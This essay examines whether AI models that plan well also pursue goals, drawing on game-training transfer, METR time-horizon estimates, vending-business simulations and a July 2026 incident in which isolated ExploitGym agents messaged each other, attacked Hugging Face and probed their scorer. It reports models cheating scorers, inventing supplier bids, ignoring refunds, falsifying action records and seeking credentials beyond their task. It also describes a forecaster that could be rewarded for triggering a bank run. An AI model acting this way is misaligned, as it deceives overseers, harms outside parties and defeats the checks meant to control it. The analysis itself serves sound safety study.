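*Gym-V* (2026) trained models to play games from images, each on a single game, and tested each model on four games. The models improved mostly at the game they had trained on. Training on FrozenLake, where the player crosses a slippery grid without falling into holes, could lower the score on the number puzzle 2048. In a separate set of puzzles that take a single answer, training on geometry slightly hurt performance on problems that need step-by-step simulation. The paper suggests that training can teach a default strategy that is wrong for the next task. Training on a broad mixture of puzzles transferred better than training on a narrow one.

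*Stratagem* (2026) has a model play against itself and tries to steer it towards reasoning that is useful outside the game. The paper distinguishes "King usually wins, so bet", which is useful only in poker, from a method that would help with any decision: list the cases, work out the expected payoff of each and pick the best. A reward for winning doesn't separate the two, because both can win the hand.

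A model that always trains against the same opponent may learn only that opponent's habits, so *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* tests its models on new games and against new opponents. It also cites a 2026 study by Sarangi and Salam, who rewarded small models for working out what other people believe. The models improved on puzzles like the ones they had practised, but not when the structure of the task changed. That pattern is closer to Drexler's separate services than to a single skill that applies everywhere, though small models may be too weak to learn a general skill.

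## Whether models that plan well also pursue goals

Even if maths training did make models better planners, that wouldn't show that they pursue goals of their own. In nearly every test so far, a tester asks the model for a plan, a move or a forecast, and the test ends once the model supplies it. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro can write a thousand-step plan for moving passengers by lift, but once a validator accepts the plan, the score is the same whether or not the model cares about the passengers.

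To write a timetable for the family moving from Leeds to Bristol, a model needs only the ability to plan. To see the move through over four months, it also needs to persist in a set task, because if the removal firm goes bust, it has to notice and book another. If the family calls the move off and the model keeps bidding for the flat, it is pursuing an outcome nobody asked for. A good timetable is no evidence of whether a model would do this, since the behaviour can arise only when the model is able to act and its instructions no longer support what it is doing.

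### How long a task can a model finish?

The best-known evidence on persistence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and times them. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

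$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where t is the time the task takes a person, p(t) is the model's estimated chance of completing it, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, the task length at which the chance is one half.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the time a model can work unattended. A model that succeeds is usually several times faster than a person. The chance of success also isn't 50% on every task of that length. GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and never completed another third.

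METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. A thousand one-hour maths problems wouldn't count as a long task, because a thousand people could each do one. The debugging example is close to Soares's picture of a long project as a series of obstacles.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put o3's horizon at about 110 minutes and found that the leading models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

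The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. The set that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more. If all 31 took exactly eight hours and β were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete about 21 of them, and a model with a 32-hour horizon about 25. The difference is only four tasks, and luck alone could easily move either count by two or three.

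Errors in the human times make this worse. They flatten the fitted curve, and when a model completes most of the tasks, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task time. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for these errors could cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out any figure from 0% to 60%.

Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. A note by METR (2026) on the limitations of horizons says that they are similar for maths but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking, partly because models' vision is poor. It estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making real coffee at about two minutes. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and a program that can check the result. The long horizons are therefore good evidence that models can keep working round obstacles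 in software, but rather weak evidence that they could do so in practical tasks such as getting a family to another city.

### Running a simulated business

Simulated businesses test a looser kind of persistence, because a business has no final answer to submit. In the original *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate one vending machine. It emails suppliers, sets prices and sends a helper to fill the machine. The difficulty is in doing all of these individually easy jobs for months.

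Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, and o3-mini with $907. The human score of $844 that xAI later cited came from one person who played for five hours.

Some runs failed badly, which the averages don't show. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that an order had arrived when it hadn't, and told the helper to stock products that weren't there. It also misread the rules and thought that ten days without sales would end the business. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, announced that it was closing down, and then tried to contact the FBI because it was still being charged the $2 fee. In other runs, the model let days pass without ordering anything. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and when the model's working memory filled up, so forgetting probably isn't the main cause.

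Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the harder successor to Vending-Bench, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs, the start-up that makes the test, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports a record average of $11,182, about 18% of that estimate. TechRepublic describes those runs as a contest between models, which would make the comparison loose.

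*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models 20 machines to run for 180 simulated days. The machines share a warehouse, new stock takes three days to arrive, and each visit to refill a machine costs 35 yuan. Each model had three runs. For comparison, the researchers wrote an ordinary stock-control program, which estimates demand from the previous 30 days and refills the machines weekly.

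| Operator | Average final assets (thousand yuan, from a start of 40) | Actions and queries per run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 3,950 |
| Stock-control program | 211 | 1,624 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 670 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 2,118 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 1,013 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 517 |

All 15 runs made money, an improvement on 2025, when a model could go a whole run without selling anything. The mistakes were also more mundane. Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times in five weeks, although it already had 2,158 units of one of them in the warehouse. DeepSeek's model paid for a visit to add four items to a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the day before. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send out 16 units of a product when three were left, corrected itself, and made the same request again on day 168.

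*MerchantBench*, a July 2026 test in which models run an online shop for a simulated year, found similar problems. Some models gradually stopped acting. Others failed to respond to feedback that arrived late, or stored a wrong assumption in their notes and kept relying on it. The best setup earned 27.3% of what human participants earned.

These results count against any simple claim that a model that reasons well will also keep to a target. But the stock-control program is a difficult case for both sides, because it returned to its target every week for six months and beat four of the five models, yet nobody would worry about its goals. Under Soares's behavioural definition, it has a very slight want, as a thermostat does, since it can adjust to a change in demand but not to a supplier who lies. Only GPT-6.1 Sol was that steady while also having a wide choice of actions, and its results come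 from only three runs of a single simulated world.

### Means and ends that nobody requested

Claude Opus 5 set its record partly by cheating. According to TechRepublic, which cites TechCrunch, it invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rival models and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The testers hadn't asked for these methods, but they had asked it to make money, so it was pursuing a goal they had set. Ruthless employees do the same. This behavior is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use such a model, but it doesn't show that the model has an aim of its own.

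A model comes closer to pursuing a goal when it exploits its scorer. The scorer is the program or model that marks an attempt, and during reinforcement learning its mark is the reward. A model exploits the scorer by getting the mark without doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the visible tests and fails on everything else. The model has then pursued a passing mark instead of the working software that the person who set the task wanted.

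Such cheating has become common enough to affect the measurements of persistence. METR searches its runs for it, has people review the suspicious ones, and rescores them before publishing a horizon. According to a published summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. The summary also mentions a case from an Anthropic safety document in which a model widened a margin of error to make a solution it had obtained by cheating look plausible to a human reviewer.

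### The July 2026 incident

The largest known case began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and wrote. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that the investigators call "highly persistent", and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

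The investigators concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the scorer worked, rather than at getting the answers to the tasks. An estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible to solve in the required way, and many of the agents had recognized that theirs was one of them. They also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached their answers. Knowing how the scorer worked looked to them like a way to pass anyway.

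The investigators had AI systems label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining in the busiest hour. The labels can overlap:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing resources or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was to get information about the scorer in about 60 of them and to get solutions in about 30. These figures are rough because the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for the analysis.

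The agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but they rarely stopped because of it. One agent declined to take part, and another blocked a plan to email a real person for access because it considered that manipulative. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They aimed their concealment at the automated scorer.

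### Consequentialist planning, or a habit of chasing reward?

Much of this looks like what the early critics described. The agents kept trying to get a passing mark by any route, although their instructions had specified the route, and they worked around obstacles, including some their overseers had put there. The program Bostrom described in 2014 began its plan by acquiring more computers, and two thirds of these agents gave shared computing resources or credentials as a reason for joining. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last one.

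Yudkowsky and Soares had restated the wanting premise and the claim about unintended targets in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On this view, training the agents to get results was enough to lead them to attack another company.

The other reading assumes much less. If cheating sometimes earned the reward during training, the model will have learned to look for whatever scores its work and do what scores well. Andon Labs takes roughly this view in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which says that models want to behave badly if their training rewards it, and then find ways to justify the behaviour to themselves. A reader commenting on the Planned Obsolescence post gives a simpler explanation, that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task and found that hiding information helped.

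Several details favour habit as the explanation. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and joined in the hope that something useful would turn up, which falls well short of the careful comparison of outcomes in the definition of consequentialist planning. They looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions but showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning, which a scorer with access to the whole transcript would also have seen. Andon Labs also found that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better in its test than the slightly older Opus 4.7, and that the later Fable 5 behaved worse again. If bad behaviour came with capability, it should have grown with each release. This evidence covers only a handful of models in one simulation, but it suggests that training details matter a good deal.

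Simple reward-seeking doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior either, since some risked failing their own tasks to get information for others. Many already expected to fail, so they often had little to lose. One researcher also told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so helping others may have been another habit.

The two readings can both be true, since habit would explain where the target came from and planning would explain how the agents pursued it. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree, and say that a trained habit of getting past obstacles is exactly what they mean by a want. The remaining disagreement is about how general the tendency is. If it is only a tendency to "get the mark on this test", it ends with the test, and developers can train most of it away by fixing their scorers. If it is a general readiness to push through obstacles,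 better scorers will change the target but won't remove the readiness.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the book's picture. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a system would have to prove itself in many less important jobs before anyone gave it serious power, and that dangerous behaviour would show up along the way. The July incident can be used as evidence for their argument, because the behaviour did show up during testing, or against it, because the test was already capable of harming another company.

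Christiano hoped that people could control what a system "wants" by changing the question. That now looks less plausible than it did in 2023, because the agents were told that only one route would count and still spent days trying to get credit for another.

### What would tell the readings apart

Psychologists test for habit in animals by teaching a rat to press a lever for food, making the food unattractive, and seeing whether the rat keeps pressing. The equivalent for a model is to convince it that nobody will use the scorer's mark, and that only an honest attempt, or an honest report that the task is impossible, has any value. A model that picks actions for their predicted effects should stop looking for the scorer straight away, while one acting from habit should keep looking for some time. Stopping wouldn't prove that a model is safe, since it might have switched to some other target.

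According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, which the July investigation didn't cover. In a second experiment, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same long tasks, one with scorers that are easy to cheat and one with scorers made as hard to cheat as possible. If the second copy finishes equally long tasks and obeys its overseers' restrictions, the behaviour came from bad scorers. If both copies work round the restrictions, that would suggest Soares's near-tautology is a fact about training.

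The family's cancelled move suggests another test, which current benchmarks mostly leave out. A model could work on a project for a simulated month before the person in charge tells it that the project is cancelled. If the models that persist longest are also the slowest to stop, persistence is hard to separate from unwanted pursuit. The two would be easy to separate if a model could run 20 vending machines for half a year and shut them down on request.

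### Forecasting systems as oracles

Forecasting systems are the closest thing so far to the oracle AI of the old dispute. They receive a question and return a probability, without acting on the answer. The best of them are about level with superforecasters on ForecastBench, so people can now get expert-level answers to hard questions about the world from systems that only answer. Karnofsky said in 2012 that answering could be separated from acting in this way, and Drexler expected useful AI to come as services of roughly this sort. Drexler's version fits less well in that the models inside these services are general ones that also write software and play chess.

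Gwern predicted that systems that choose what to do next would beat those that don't, and the way the leading forecasting systems work supports this. Models that don't search barely beat a forecast of 50% on every question, while the leading entries are scaffolds that choose what to search for and hand parts of the work to other models. But these choices serve only to gather information, and Karnofsky had already accepted that people might let a trusted tool do some of that unsupervised.

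A subtler worry is that an oracle can become more accurate by influencing what it predicts. For most tournament questions, the forecaster can't change the true probability. A bot's forecast of the warmest July on record, for example, doesn't affect the temperature. But suppose a bank has a 50% chance of a run on its deposits. An honest forecast of 50% has an average Brier score of 0.25. If announcing 90% frightens enough customers to raise the probability to 90%, the average score improves to 0.09. Training for accuracy would then reward the announcement that caused the run, even though the system only answered a question.

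Because of competition, some forecasters are already used as more than oracles. The Preseen developer made nearly $2 million on a prediction market by letting an AI's probabilities decide which bets to place. In a betting market, it is easy to add the one step that separates Karnofsky's tool from an agent, and developers who leave it out lose the profit to somebody faster.
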